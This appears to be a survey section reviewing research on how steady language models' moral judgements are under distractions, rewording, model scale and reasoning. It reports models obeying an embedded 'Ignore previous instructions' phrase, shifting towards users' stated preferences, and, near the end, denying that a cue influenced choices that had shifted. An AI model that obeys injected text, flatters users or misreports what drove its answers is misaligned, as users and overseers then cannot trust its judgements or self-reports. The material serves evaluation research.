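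They then generated balanced cases and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences and leaned less towards one label. But more capable models did not always lean less. GPT-3.5 chose the two labels almost equally often (46% and 49%), while GPT-4 chose "Case 1" 33% of the time and "Case 2" 59%.

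The 70B model's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets were the most stable when the prompt changed. The models did well when one option killed people and the other spared them, which suggests that they understood the task and became unstable when the choice was hard. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers tested the 16 prompt versions only on open models.

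### Omission bias and yes–no bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Yes–no bias is the tendency to favour one answer however the question is phrased. If a user asks "Should Dana tell her colleague about the scratch?" and then "Should Dana say nothing about the scratch?", a model that answers "no" both times gives contradictory advice.

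Cheung, Maier and Lieder studied both tendencies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They concluded that these biases are stronger in models than in people, but this does not show whether larger models are less biased than smaller ones.

A model's tendency to favour one answer label can easily distort a test of omission bias. In the original Moral Machine prompts, "Case 1" was always the action, so Llama 2's tendency to choose "Case 1" looked like a preference for action. With the cases balanced, Oh and Demberg found it hard to say that the models preferred either action or inaction. A fair comparison between model sizes would need each dilemma in both wordings, with the labels and the order balanced.

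### Consequences, emotion and family ties

Sauter and Schirmer did look for a relation with model size, but they changed the cases in ways that may matter morally. They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas from MoralChoice, and they reviewed the variations by hand. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that his death could prevent further crimes. The emotional variation adds the hostages' screams, and the relational variation makes the hostages "your family".

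Fifteen of the 22 models have public parameter counts. The next table groups them by size and shows how many percentage points the probability of breaking the rule rose on average. "Close calls" are clean cases in which that probability was between 40% and 60%.

| Parameters | Models | Close calls | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 11 | 17.0% | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
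| 10–100 billion | 2 | 5.6% | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 6.5% | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity increases with scale and call it an "emergent" property of larger models. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the models have more than 10 billion parameters. The two largest, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, are successive versions of the same size, and the group of small models includes several much older ones. The difference for consequences is also very small compared with the variation among the small models, whose standard deviation is 4.6 points. The relational result is stronger, since the largest models' average is more than three standard deviations above the small models' average.

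However, the researchers found that larger and newer models in the Llama and Qwen families tended to reverse their verdicts less often. The two findings are compatible because larger models had fewer verdicts close enough for a shift to reverse.

Whether more sensitivity is a fault depends on which detail of the case is changed. Preventing further crimes is an additional benefit, so it is reasonable for a model to give it some weight. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, though they would not want a judge to act on that. Sauter and Schirmer similarly suggest that a legal system may need to suppress such sensitivity, while a personal assistant may need some of it. A larger model that responds more to family ties may be accounting for a consideration that a smaller one missed.

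Some of the shift might still come simply from changing the text. The researchers acknowledge that they included no morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Most models started below 50%, so anything that made them less certain would push them up towards 50% and look like greater willingness to break the rule. Uncertainty can't explain everything, since even models that started near 50% moved upwards. Length probably doesn't explain the relational shifts either, because those variations average only one or two words longer than the clean cases.

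People also shifted in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Their probability of choosing to break the rule rose by 12.2 points for family and friends, 10.5 for emotional details and 8.3 for consequences. Most models responded most to consequences. Larger models did not match people's shifts on individual dilemmas more closely than smaller models did. For each variation, the highest correlation with people's shifts came from a model with about 7 billion parameters, while the correlations for GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, were all 0.11 or lower.

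These correlations are rough. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so only about 33 people judged each version. The estimated human shift on a single dilemma is therefore typically off by about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. The survey is good evidence that people respond to these variations, but weak evidence about which models respond on the same dilemmas as people.

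Sensitivity does not change consistently across generations either. It rose in newer Llama and DeepSeek models and fell in newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-5.1 moved by 5.3, 3.7 and 4.7 points on the consequentialist, emotional and relational variations, compared with averages of 10.1, 8.2 and 6.7 for the four OpenAI models. Training seems to matter a good deal. OpenHermes and Zephyr, both built on Mistral 7B, flipped more often than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, even though they had fewer close calls.

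Sauter and Schirmer also changed a model's sensitivity without changing its size. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the internal numbers it computes from the text, as it read the clean cases and their variations. They subtracted the clean activations from those for the variations and averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases in which the model had shifted further. Adding this average to the activations while the model was running made it more sensitive, and subtracting enough of it removed the average shift. This also lowered the model's scores on general tests by one to three points.

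### Point of view and the form of the question

van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not compare sizes. They tested one model from each of four developers on their Reddit disputes and found that some changes to the story or the prompt mattered far more than small edits to details.

| Model | Noise floor | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
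| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |

Only the last two models have public sizes. DeepSeek V3, a mixture of experts, has about nine times as many total parameters as Qwen2.5 72B. Its flip rates were slightly lower for point of view and for both changes to the prompt, but slightly higher for persuasion. Because the two models also differ in developer and training, this comparison is almost no evidence about the effect of scale.

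Some of the persuasion cues, which are sentences that might influence a listener, are also evidence. For example, a narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" reveals something relevant. Adding a sentence saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points.

In one dispute, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was wrong. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. A sycophantic model should have moved towards his view instead. But the edit also removed his self-doubt, which some readers would count in his favour.

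Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, well above the noise floor. Third-person versions flipped 27.3% and first-person versions 21.3%. The first-person figure is surprising, because people who post on this forum already write in the first person. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's printed example, the first-person version only changes the forum's abbreviation "AITA" to "Am I at fault". Their prompts for the rewritten disputes also use different verdict labels from the forum's own. The new labels and the missing forum language may therefore cause much of the apparent sensitivity to point of view. Oh and Demberg's experiment makes this more plausible, since changing the labels alone changed many of the answers.

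The last two columns of the table come from an experiment that varied the form of the request. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One variant reversed that order, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when given the same prompt again, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. Each figure is based on 100 unedited disputes and is typically off by three to five points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two models.

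Across a larger sample of 1,200 disputes, some of them edited, pairs of these structured prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.55. Its formula is

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 28%, so the prompts achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

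In the paper, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three alternative prompts. That figure appears to include a prompt that gave the model the dispute without instructions and let it reply freely. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted those replies into the five verdicts, but it agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, so some of the mismatches must be sorting errors. On unedited disputes, about 65% of verdicts matched across the three structured prompts, which is a better measure of the models' own consistency.

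Even that figure may make the models look less steady than they would be on ordinary posts. The researchers chose equal numbers of disputes from four kinds of verdict, so disputes in which only the other party was at fault made up a quarter of the sample, compared with more than half of verdicts in the full collection. These verdicts are also the least likely to flip. Because of this sampling, the paper's claim that changes to the prompt matter more than any change to the story rests on a comparison between two different mixtures of cases.

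Researchers could test the effect of size fairly simply with Llama 3.1, which comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They could give all three the 16 prompts, repeating the original several times to measure noise. Adding Sauter and Schirmer's variations would show whether the larger versions ignore formatting while still responding to reasons. For the newest commercial models, the most relevant evidence is still Tennant and colleagues' finding that the order of a user's reasons often changed the verdict, so wording still matters for highly capable models.

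## Why might a more capable model be easier to sway?

A more capable model may be easier to sway because it detects cues that a weaker one misses, follows prompts more readily or reproduces human excuses more accurately. But larger models also tend to favour one option more strongly on clean cases and may be better at recognising which details matter, which should make them steadier. These effects can occur together, which may be why flip rates rise with size in some model families and fall in others.

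### Closeness to human choices

Larger models improve most clearly in how closely their moral choices match people's. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 cases that varied nine factors, such as the age and number of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally.

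For each factor, Takemoto calculated its average effect on the model's choices. If a model spares the younger person 75% of the time and the older one 25%, age has an effect of 0.5. The corresponding effects for people come from the 40 million decisions in the original experiment. With *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>9</sub> for the model's effects and *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>9</sub> for people's, the distance between them is

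D = √[(m<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (m<sub>9</sub> − h<sub>9</sub>)²]

This distance shrank as model size S grew, following a power law:

D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times as large has a distance about 21% smaller, because 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a 1,024-fold increase in size, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The largest configuration in the study was about 3,700 times the size of the smallest, and the law predicts that the distance falls by only 56% across that range.

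Model size explains half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50). A typical configuration was about 20% closer to people, or 25% further from them, than expected from its size and family, so choosing a well-trained model can matter about as much as choosing one ten times larger. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are third-party estimates.

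Takemoto added no distractions and did not reword the prompts, so none of this is direct evidence about robustness. Two models could each spare the younger person in 75% of cases, and so show the same age effect, but differ in how steady they are. The first might always give the same answer to the same case, while the second chooses at random, with a 75% chance of sparing the younger person each time. If every case were run twice, the second model would give conflicting answers in 37.5% of cases on average (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A third model that always spared the younger person would be perfectly steady, but its age preference would be further from people's than that of either of the other two.

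Takemoto also observes that large models differ less from one another in how far their judgements are from people's, and describes their judgement as more reliable. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them gives steady answers. Among the smallest models, however, some of the improvement may come from less random answering, because a model that answers at random has nine effects of zero, which puts it far from people.

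Agreement with people on clean cases is also a poor guide to how a model responds when a case changes. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 13 of 20 clean dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a model with about 7 billion parameters, agreed on 7. Yet when the dilemmas were varied, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's did on two of the three kinds of variation. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas.

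### The quality of moral reasoning

Larger models' written reasoning about moral cases is not always better than that of smaller models. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios. A typical criterion is that the model identifies a particular consideration or explains a trade-off. *MOREBENCH* tested 14 models on 500 of the scenarios, using another model to check the reasoning each wrote before its answer against these criteria.

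The table shows the percentage of criteria satisfied in two of the five categories.

| Family, larger to smaller | Identifying considerations | Weighing them logically |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (full, Mini, Nano) | 55.9, 58.9, 55.0 | 51.5, 53.0, 50.6 |
| Claude 4 (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4) | 52.8, 58.1 | 43.3, 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite) | 32.1, 36.9, 33.3 | 26.9, 33.2, 28.4 |
| GPT-oss (120B, 20B) | 48.8, 55.9 | 47.0, 54.5 |
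| Qwen3 (235B, 30B) | 69.1, 69.0 | 65.1, 64.7 |

The largest model did not have the highest overall score in any of the five families. In one scenario about an AI chess tutor, GPT-5 Mini identified the possibility that students who relied on the tutor would think less independently and do worse in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

The researchers suggest that larger models can work out more of the problem without writing down the steps, while smaller ones have to write them down and so satisfy more criteria. They cite as support a second score that corrects for length, on which the largest model came first in every family except Gemini 2.5.

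That correction is too crude to show why the ranking reverses. It multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides by the average number of characters, so a model that writes half as much for the same score doubles its result. Reasoning that scores 60 in 4,000 characters ends up with 15, while reasoning that scores 50 in 2,000 characters ends up with 25. The reversal therefore shows that the larger models wrote less, but they may have weighed considerations without writing them down or left them out of their reasoning altogether. Asking each model afterwards about the missing considerations would help to distinguish these explanations.

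For most commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. They had full reasoning at more than one size for only two families, GPT-oss and Qwen3, and the two Qwen3 models nearly tie. The evidence that larger models write worse moral reasoning is strongest for GPT-oss, but it comes from a single comparison between two sizes.

*MOREBENCH* scores also had almost no correlation with results on general tests of mathematics, coding, expert knowledge and user preference (between −0.25 and 0.22). With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. General capability could therefore still predict this kind of moral reasoning moderately well, though clearly not precisely.

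### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The best-known explanations for why performance might fall with size come from a contest McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries, gave prizes to 11 and proposed four causes. The results are dated because the models were GPT-4 and its predecessors and contemporaries, but the causes are still useful as hypotheses.

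A strong prior is a habit from training that overrides the prompt. When researchers asked models to end a quotation with "heavy" and gave them "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models were more likely to answer "fonder". Unwanted imitation means copying human mistakes. When the premises were that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog, larger models often rejected the valid conclusion that he has no pet, as people also do.

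A third cause is what McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. It need not involve a distraction in the sense used here. When asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of…", small models answered at random, while larger ones did the easier task of completing the sentence without the "not" and chose "dog".

The last cause is a misleading pattern in the prompt's examples. In one task, the prompt contained ten bets, and every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. The final bet had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an expected loss of $46.70, but it happened to win. Larger models tended to say that taking it was the right decision.

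Many of these declines reversed at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. With one worked example added to the prompt, performance on those four tasks either recovered at larger sizes or stayed flat.

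Wei and colleagues speculate that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do both and choose correctly. But the recoveries were often incomplete. On some tasks the 540-billion-parameter model still did no better than the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4 later did well on the pet problem and the bets but badly on the altered quotations.

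In an early study, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, researchers at the AI company Imbue misled GPT-3 by slightly rewording everyday moral cases from the ETHICS benchmark. Among models up to the size of GPT-3, larger ones were often more certain of the wrong answer. How the researchers selected the cases may partly explain this. If they compared models on rewordings they had kept because GPT-3 got them wrong, GPT-3 was bound to look bad, and smaller models that guessed would have looked better.

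### How these causes could affect moral judgement

Applying these causes to distractions in moral cases is mostly conjecture. Unwanted imitation could make larger models easier to sway if, as Shaw and colleagues suggest, models learn from human stories to connect bad experiences with bad behaviour. A larger model predicts human text better, so it may also learn this connection better. McKenzie and colleagues cite older studies in which larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often and showed more social bias when a question was ambiguous, so this kind of imitation does occur. But with moral distractions, neither Shaw and colleagues' untuned models nor Sauter and Schirmer's larger models behaved as we would expect from imitation.

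The idea that capable models notice more cues has better support, at least for images. Liu and colleagues invented justifications for bad behaviour and gave them to models either in the prompt or as words written on the picture. In cases about personal morality, the 7B version of LLaVA 1.5 changed 36.8% of its verdicts when the justification was in the prompt and only 3.2% when it was on the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model of the same size, the figures were 34.4% and 29.6%. The older model was swayed by bad arguments in the prompt but seems to have been unable to read them on the picture. Reading ability isn't the whole explanation, because some newer models also responded much less to the picture. InternVL3.5 14B, for example, changed 64.0% of its verdicts when the justification was in the prompt and 25.0% when it was on the picture.

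A more capable model might be easier to sway because it notices subtler hints in a distracting passage, though for text this remains a conjecture. Almost any current model can understand a story about rotten fish, but a stronger one might also pick up a narrator's faintly guilty tone.

If noticing a cue and dismissing it are separate abilities, the flip rate can rise and then fall as models become more capable. For example, a small model might notice a cue in 10% of cases and always follow it, a medium one might notice it in 80% and dismiss it in 25% of those, and a large one might always notice it and dismiss it 90% of the time. Their flip rates would be 10%, 60% and 10%. The small model would rarely flip because it seldom notices the cue, and the large one because it usually dismisses it. A study of only the small and medium models would find inverse scaling.

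A third possibility is that more capable models defer more to the text in their prompts. In one contest task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved with training computation up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, then fell as models began to obey sentences such as "Ignore previous instructions". Some of the worst performers were large models given extra training to be helpful. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was especially likely to keep growing with model size, but noted that developers could train models to separate instructions from other text.

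The same tendency may make models follow a tick on a photograph or the mood of a story, but this is a conjecture, because moral distractions rarely contain instructions. It fits the results for frontier models, which moved towards a user's stated opinion but hardly reacted to a remark about the weather. Those models could read both remarks, so noticing a remark can't by itself explain the difference.

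A strong prior should have the opposite effect. If a case closely resembles a famous dilemma, a larger model may repeat the familiar verdict whatever text precedes the case. That would look like robustness, but the model might also ignore a fact that should change its answer. In the trolley problem, for example, it might recommend diverting the trolley to save five people even after the user has said all five are already dead. Applying this idea to ethical judgements is also conjecture.

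### Wider margins and better recognition

The more strongly a model favours one option, the larger the shift needed to change its verdict. If a distraction lowers the log-odds of the right action by 1, a model that gives that action a 60% probability falls to about 36% and changes its verdict, while one that starts at 90% falls to about 77% and keeps it.

Larger models have fewer close calls in Sauter and Schirmer's data, which probably partly explains why they reverse their verdicts less often. But having few close calls does not guarantee steadiness. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 had few, yet they often reversed their verdicts when the researchers added emotional details or further consequences. Some of those reversals may have been reasonable, since such additions can matter morally.

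Sauter and Schirmer also report that models which follow moral rules more on clean cases shift just as much as the others. Across the 22 models, a difference of 10 points in the average probability of breaking a rule on clean cases corresponded to a difference of 9 to 11 points after the variations. They conclude that a model's sensitivity does not depend on its initial preference. But a model with an average of 50% could be undecided on every case or certain on each one, so this comparison does not test the effect of margins.

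A study of shopping decisions comes closer. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They varied details such as whether the buyer paid with a gift card or from a current account. The buyer kept any unspent money either way. The gift card made models 36% more likely to choose the more expensive product, although it changed neither product. Such details had less effect when the model's choice was firmer to begin with, as the margin explanation predicts.

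Larger models were still not consistently less sensitive. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, while the larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive than the smaller ones. Sun and colleagues tested purchases, where a buyer's mood may legitimately affect what they want, so their results support the mechanism but do not show how strong it is in moral cases.

A more capable model may also be steadier because it is better at recognising what is relevant. This should reduce both the number of flips and the underlying shift, but only when the added material is irrelevant. Wider margins would reduce only the flips. Sauter and Schirmer's largest models responded more strongly to family ties, which fits this account. But without irrelevant details for comparison, the result fits equally well with those models being more sensitive to everything.

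### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different effects of model size, provided that researchers measure shifts in log-odds and test both relevant and irrelevant additions on the same cases.

| Explanation | Effect of an irrelevant addition as models grow | Effect of a relevant fact as models grow | A test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human excuses | Larger after unpleasant stories, little change after neutral ones | No clear prediction | Ask what the person *should* do; the effect should shrink |
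| Noticing more cues | Larger until every model can detect the addition | Larger | Ask each model to describe the cue; those that can't should not shift |
| Deferring to the prompt | Larger if the addition hints at an answer | Larger, especially if the user stresses it | Present the same hint as the user's view, then as a stranger's |
| Stronger priors | Smaller in familiar cases | Smaller in familiar cases | Compare a famous dilemma with an unfamiliar one of the same form |
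| Wider margins | Same shift, fewer flips | Same shift, fewer flips | Compare models on cases where they start equally undecided |
| Better recognition of relevance | Smaller | Same or larger | Check whether the gap between the two effects widens |

Researchers could easily add the test for wider margins to existing studies. For each model, they would select the cases in which it gives the right action a probability of 55% to 65%. If wider margins were the only advantage of size, large and small models would flip equally often on these cases. The selected cases would differ between models, so researchers would also need to check that they were of similar kinds.

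Results for GPT-4.1 suggest that more than one explanation applies. Wide margins can explain why it lost so few percentage points on Shaw and colleagues' clear-cut cases, but not why it was also steadier than the small models when judging other people's behaviour, where scores were well below the maximum. It may have been better at recognising what was relevant, or its training may have differed in ways unrelated to size.

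## Does reasoning before answering make judgements steadier?

Reasoning before answering helped three models from 2024 and 2025 ignore irrelevant sentences in forced moral choices, but in the same study it more than tripled the effect of slanted examples. On simple counting tasks, some models became easier to distract the longer they reasoned.

### How reasoning could help or hurt

Reasoning before answering can help a model set irrelevant material aside, but it can also lead the model to use that material. Each word a model writes depends on the text before it, so its reasoning can influence its verdict. Suppose a model is given the story about rotten fish and then Dana's case. It might write "The smell has nothing to do with the bicycle", which could help keep the story from affecting the verdict. Or it might write "Dana has had an unpleasant morning, so she could leave this for another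 day", which could make the verdict more lenient.

Researchers use three comparisons to study whether reasoning first makes judgements steadier, and these are easy to confuse. Switching reasoning on and off in one model tests the effect of reasoning. Comparing shorter with longer reasoning tests how the amount matters, since a few sentences could help even if several pages hurt. The third comparison is between a model trained to reason and an ordinary one. These models also differ in their training, so a difference in steadiness may have little to do with what the model writes before it answers.

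Turning thinking mode on or off is a less uniform change than it sounds. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) changes only that setting in five frontier models, and asks whether "thinking mode" is comparable across companies at all.

Two small tests compared models with reasoning on and off, and found modest effects at most. In Qwen3-4B, reasoning reduced the effect of Shaw and colleagues' unpleasant stories when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. When Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the models' average sensitivity to consequences, emotional details and family ties changed by no more than 1.5 points. These factors may matter morally, so good reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove their effect.

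### Pushing each cue both ways

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning against several kinds of influence in a larger study, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, which is on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. They presented each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue reversed to favour option B.

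GPT-5.2 shows why it matters to test user preferences in both directions. Without reasoning, it saved young people rather than old people 58% of the time when there was no cue, 89% when the user preferred saving the young, and 74% when the user preferred saving the old. The same pattern appeared in all ten rewordings of the user's remark that the researchers tried. Testing only a preference for the young would have suggested that the model gives in to the user.

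They measure each cue's effect as the shift in log-odds towards the option it favours, and asymmetry as the difference between the shifts produced by two opposite cues. If one cue raises the choice of young people from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.98. If the opposite cue raises the choice of old people from 40% to 45%, the shift is 0.20. The asymmetry is then 0.78 in favour of the young.

The study covers three tasks:

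- **Triage.** The model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five rich people or four poor people. The groups differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness.
- **BBQ.** This benchmark for social bias contains ambiguous scenes. In one, a grandmother and her grandson try to book a taxi, and the model has to guess who was uncomfortable using the phone. The researchers removed the answer "unknown".
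- **DailyDilemmas.** These are everyday choices, such as whether an injured footballer should play in an important match. The cues favour a value, such as courage, instead of a group.

The seven cues were the user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey, vague hearsay, a claim about what a good AI assistant would do, an assigned identity, and three examples in which the favoured option won. Most of these hint at an answer, so they are not pure distractions, and a survey or a user's preference may deserve a little weight.

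The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, a cue shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the clean prompts shifted choices by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so noise explains little of the cues' effect. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek chose the older person 47% of the time on one set of BBQ questions, and adding a single sentence changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the sentence's direction.

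Even where a model had no detectable preference on the clean prompt, opposite cues often had unequal effects. The asymmetry was statistically significant in 44% of these conditions on triage, 39% on BBQ and 9% on DailyDilemmas. The BBQ figure comes from only 28 conditions and drops to 29% after correction for the number of tests.

Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the option they favoured. This happened in 17.7% of significant shifts on triage and 10.5% on BBQ, but almost never on DailyDilemmas. In a small trial with a more realistic hospital prompt, GPT-5.2 prioritised patients arriving by private ambulance 53% of the time. When the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred those patients, the figure fell to 12%. The model's choice depended heavily on that remark, even if one approves of its resistance to favouritism.

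### What reasoning changed

The study compared answers with and without reasoning, but the method varied by model. DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Grok have a reasoning setting, which the researchers switched between off and low. For Qwen, they compared two separately released versions, one of them built for reasoning. Llama has no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step. The table gives the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, without and then with reasoning.

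| Model | Triage, log-odds | Triage, points | BBQ, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 22 → 22 | 1.00 → 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 7 → 7 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.22 → 0.85 | 16 → 12 | Not tested with reasoning |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.56 → 1.11 | 18 → 18 | 0.86 → 1.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 → 0.57 | 16 → 12 | 0.89 → 0.71 |

Blandfort and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduced sensitivity to distraction on triage. Sensitivity fell for four of the five models when measured in log-odds, but only for Grok and Llama when measured in percentage points. With reasoning, the models' choices between groups without distractions were closer to 50%. A shift of a given number of percentage points is smaller in log-odds near 50%, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in starting point.

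On BBQ, reasoning increased sensitivity in three of the four models tested. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the scenes contain no evidence for either answer and the models could not reply "unknown". A model that reasons carefully might well use the cue because it has no other basis for choosing.

The effect of reasoning depended heavily on the kind of cue. On triage, reasoning cut the effect of the user's preference, emotional appeals and assigned identities by an average of 65% in log-odds. On BBQ, it weakened the same cues by only 5% to 26%, and on DailyDilemmas it did not clearly reduce average sensitivity. The abstract's statement that social pressure weakens "across benchmarks" is therefore too strong. With reasoning, surveys, hearsay and appeals to good assistants had less influence on triage but more on BBQ.

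When models reasoned before answering, the influence of the three slanted examples rose by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. DeepSeek, for instance, inferred that its task was to put rich people first. People usually supply examples to show what they want, so looking for a rule is sensible, even if this rule is repugnant. The exact increase is uncertain because Qwen's reasoning version failed to give a valid answer 61% of the time when the examples favoured the rich and 15% when they favoured the poor, and the researchers discarded those cases.

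Backfires, or shifts against the cue, became rarer with reasoning. On triage they fell from 75% to 27% of GPT-5.2's significant shifts. But GPT-5.2 was not much steadier, because its average shift changed direction rather than shrinking, from 0.16 in log-odds against the cue to 0.18 towards it.

The written reasoning gives some evidence that models can set a cue aside. When a model wrote that it rejected the cue, the median shift was zero. But a few choices shifted a lot even though the reasoning never mentioned the cue. Reasoning also led models to apply a simple rule more consistently. They saved the larger group in 97% of triage choices, up from 82%. A stray remark is less likely to change a choice based on a firm rule like this, but the rule doesn't apply to the many moral cases where there are no numbers to compare.

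### Sentences with no bearing on the choice

In the appendix experiment most relevant to distraction, Blandfort and colleagues replaced four of the cues with sentences that named the same group but had nothing to do with saving anyone. One was that the group listens to more jazz, and another was that the user would be happy if its members "preferred the color purple". The next table shows the average shifts across the four sentences, calculated from the paper's figures.

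| Model | Shift without reasoning, in log-odds | Shift with reasoning, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.02 | 0.15 |

A shift of 2.02 in log-odds would move a choice from 50% to 88%, while a shift of 0.15 would move it from 50% to 54%. Reasoning reduced the effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and sentence and barely changed it in the other. The models had stronger preferences without reasoning, which may exaggerate the improvement in log-odds, but Llama's improvement is probably too large for this to be the only explanation.

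This is good evidence that a little reasoning can help a model ignore an irrelevant sentence. But it covers only triage choices involving age, gender and wealth, and the irrelevant sentences are much milder than a story about a drunk man grabbing your sleeve.

Even with reasoning on, adding gibberish or a false sum to the prompt changed some models' choices. Llama's choices shifted significantly in 8 of 18 tests, GPT-5.2's in 3 and DeepSeek's in none. Chance alone would produce about one such shift per model. The false sum made GPT-5.2 save the larger group about 93% of the time instead of 80%. Most people would consider that an improvement, but a false sum gives no reason for it. No one ran these tests without reasoning, so the results can't show whether reasoning helped.

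### What models said about the cues

The researchers also asked two models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them, and whether it had, after they had made their choices. In 78% of significant backfire trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice, although the choices had shifted away from the option the cue favoured.

The figure comes mostly from GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. DeepSeek supplied the other 100, and its responses acknowledged the influence in 92% of them. Both models ran without reasoning, so the result does not show whether reasoning improves a model's account of itself.

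The share of false answers may be lower than 78%, because the researchers classified whole conditions as backfires, not individual choices. Suppose a model chooses young people in 60 of 100 trials without an added sentence, and in 50 of 100 trials with a sentence favouring the young. All 100 trials with the sentence count as backfire trials, but the sentence may have changed only ten choices. In the other 90, a model that denied any effect would be right.

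One of the printed denials may well be true. GPT-5.2's response mentioned the hearsay about saving elderly people but gave a different reason for choosing the other group, which was that this "saves more people (3 vs 2)". That reason is plausible because the model almost always saves the larger group in age cases without any cue.

Comparing cues that backfired with cues that worked gives better evidence of a gap between stated and actual influence. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported the influence in 79% of trials where the cue had worked, but in only 25% where it had backfired. On triage, the figures were 31% and 17%. The model seems more likely to recognise when it has followed a cue than when it has reacted against one, though differences in the size of the shifts could also contribute.

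### Honesty under temptation

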